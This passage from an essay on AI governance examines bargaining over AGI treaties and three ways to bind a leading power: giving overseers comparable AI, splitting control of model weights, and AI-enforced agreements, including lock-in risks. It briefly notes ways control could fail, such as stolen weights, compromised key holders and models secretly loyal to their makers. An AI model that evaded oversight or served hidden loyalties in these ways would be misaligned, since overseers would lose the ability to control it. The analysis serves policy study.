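The later agreement is worth more in total because the negotiators know more, but the other countries get about a third of what they would have got from an earlier one. The leader therefore has a strong incentive to wait. MacAskill's draft treaty for an AGI project runs this risk because its permanent terms could come as late as five years after AGI.

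Countries with weaker AI may not lose their leverage all at once. MacAskill argues in his Forethought essay that chips would limit further AI progress, and that the factories and machines needed to make them take a long time to build. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, which hold essential parts of the supply chain, would therefore have substantial bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion. Democratic allies of the United States could increase theirs by building data centres or factories for the most advanced chips. MacAskill would hold his convention during this short period, which could be hard to recognise until it has passed.

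A leader might also accept limits early to avoid a gamble. MacAskill points out that a guaranteed 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of all of it and a 20% chance of nothing. This is a good argument for a country that might still lose the race, but a weak one for a country that is 99% sure of winning.

Negotiators could settle early who may inspect data centres, who controls the chips and what happens if later talks fail, and leave the technical limits until they know more. Suppose the early terms guaranteed the leader 40 and the others 30 if the later talks failed. An agreement worth 120 would then give the leader 65 and the others 55, instead of 104 and 16. But this works only if the early terms still bind the leader after the gap opens. There are three main proposals for making them do so.

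### Giving overseers comparable AI

If the licensing board had AI as good as the company's, its members could check arguments and look for loopholes as fast as the company could. Some evidence suggests that overseers could keep up, at least in persuasion. In earlier experiments with nearly 77,000 British participants, researchers trained very small, widely available models to be as persuasive as the largest ones, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025). MacAskill also proposes giving citizens very capable AI advisers and having armed forces buy AI from several suppliers.

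However, to protect herself from someone else's persuasive AI, a board member needs an AI that can check dozens of claims as they arrive, not just a persuasive one of her own. Hackenburg and colleagues compared persuaders and did not test defences, so their results don't show how well this would work. They also warn that the companies that supply AI could decide which positions their models will argue for. A board that rents its AI from the company it oversees would be in a weak position. As Peterson notes, an attacker needs to exploit only one of the many weak points that defenders have to secure.

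Giving the board comparable AI therefore mainly helps prevent a capability gap, and does little to show that the procedures would survive one. Lawmakers could give the board a right to use each company's most capable model on computers the company doesn't control. They would have to do this early, while they could still make companies comply, and the board would need to test whether each model was secretly loyal to its maker.

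### Physical control

Physical controls, such as splitting the key to a model's weights among several governments, address the first failure path directly because they don't depend on the company obeying. The governments also don't need to understand the model to refuse, so this check should suffer less from the loss of judgement that Rost describes.

But someone could win over the people who hold the key, or steal the weights while the model is running. The company could also train a new model on chips that nobody else controls. If building its own chip supply took three years, import controls might restrain it for about that long. Rost adds that nobody has yet demonstrated a technical constraint that would hold however capable the AI became. Physical control can therefore give people time to negotiate, but only until the company can supply its own chips.

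### Agreements that AI enforces

Countries might instead build an AI system powerful enough to stop any of them from breaking their agreement. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that such agreements could last indefinitely, even if both sides came to regret them. A single country could also commit itself irrevocably, for example to retaliate against a nuclear attack even if retaliation would harm its own people.

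*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how AI might let an institution preserve its founders' intentions. Human institutions change partly because their founders die and their successors have different values. An AI system's goals are digital data, which its operators could store in many places and copy without errors. If a dispute arose about what the founders meant, the institution could consult a preserved AI that knew their intentions in detail. The paper suggests that such an institution could last for millions of years or more if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and let it defend itself. Forethought describes a simpler version, in which a regime keeps a copy of a perfectly loyal model and regularly replaces its AI workforce with fresh copies.

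These are arguments about what future technology could allow, and no such institution exists. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, also by MacAskill, nevertheless includes AGI-enforced institutions among the very long-lasting changes he considers fairly likely within our lifetimes. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds that concentrated power could become permanent if defence became much easier than attack. In that case, whoever first settled a star system might hold it indefinitely.

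AI enforcement could bind even the strongest country to a procedure, provided the countries built the system before anyone could overpower it. It would also make small flaws in the procedure much more dangerous. If an amendment rule has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a permanent deadlock, the chance of deadlock is about 2% over the 19 years that a national constitution typically lasts, 63% over a thousand years, and nearly 100% over ten thousand.

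People can usually escape a constitutional deadlock by reinterpreting, bypassing or replacing the text. An AI system that perfectly enforced the founders' intentions could block all three. The objection to fixed rules would then apply to the amendment rule itself, and more strongly than it does to a compute limit.

MacAskill proposes renewal votes to prevent this. For example, an AI system could enforce a treaty for 20 years and then shut down unless the members voted to continue. But once it shut down, the strongest country would be free to do as it liked. If the members could switch the system off at any time, anyone who won them over could have it switched off and then do as they liked.

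Drafters could reduce both dangers by having the AI enforce very little. It might guarantee that members can meet every 20 years, vote freely and change any other part of the treaty, including the limits on AI. The drafters would still have to decide in advance who counts as a member and how many votes each one gets. If digital people later had a good claim to vote, the system might keep excluding them for as long as it ran.
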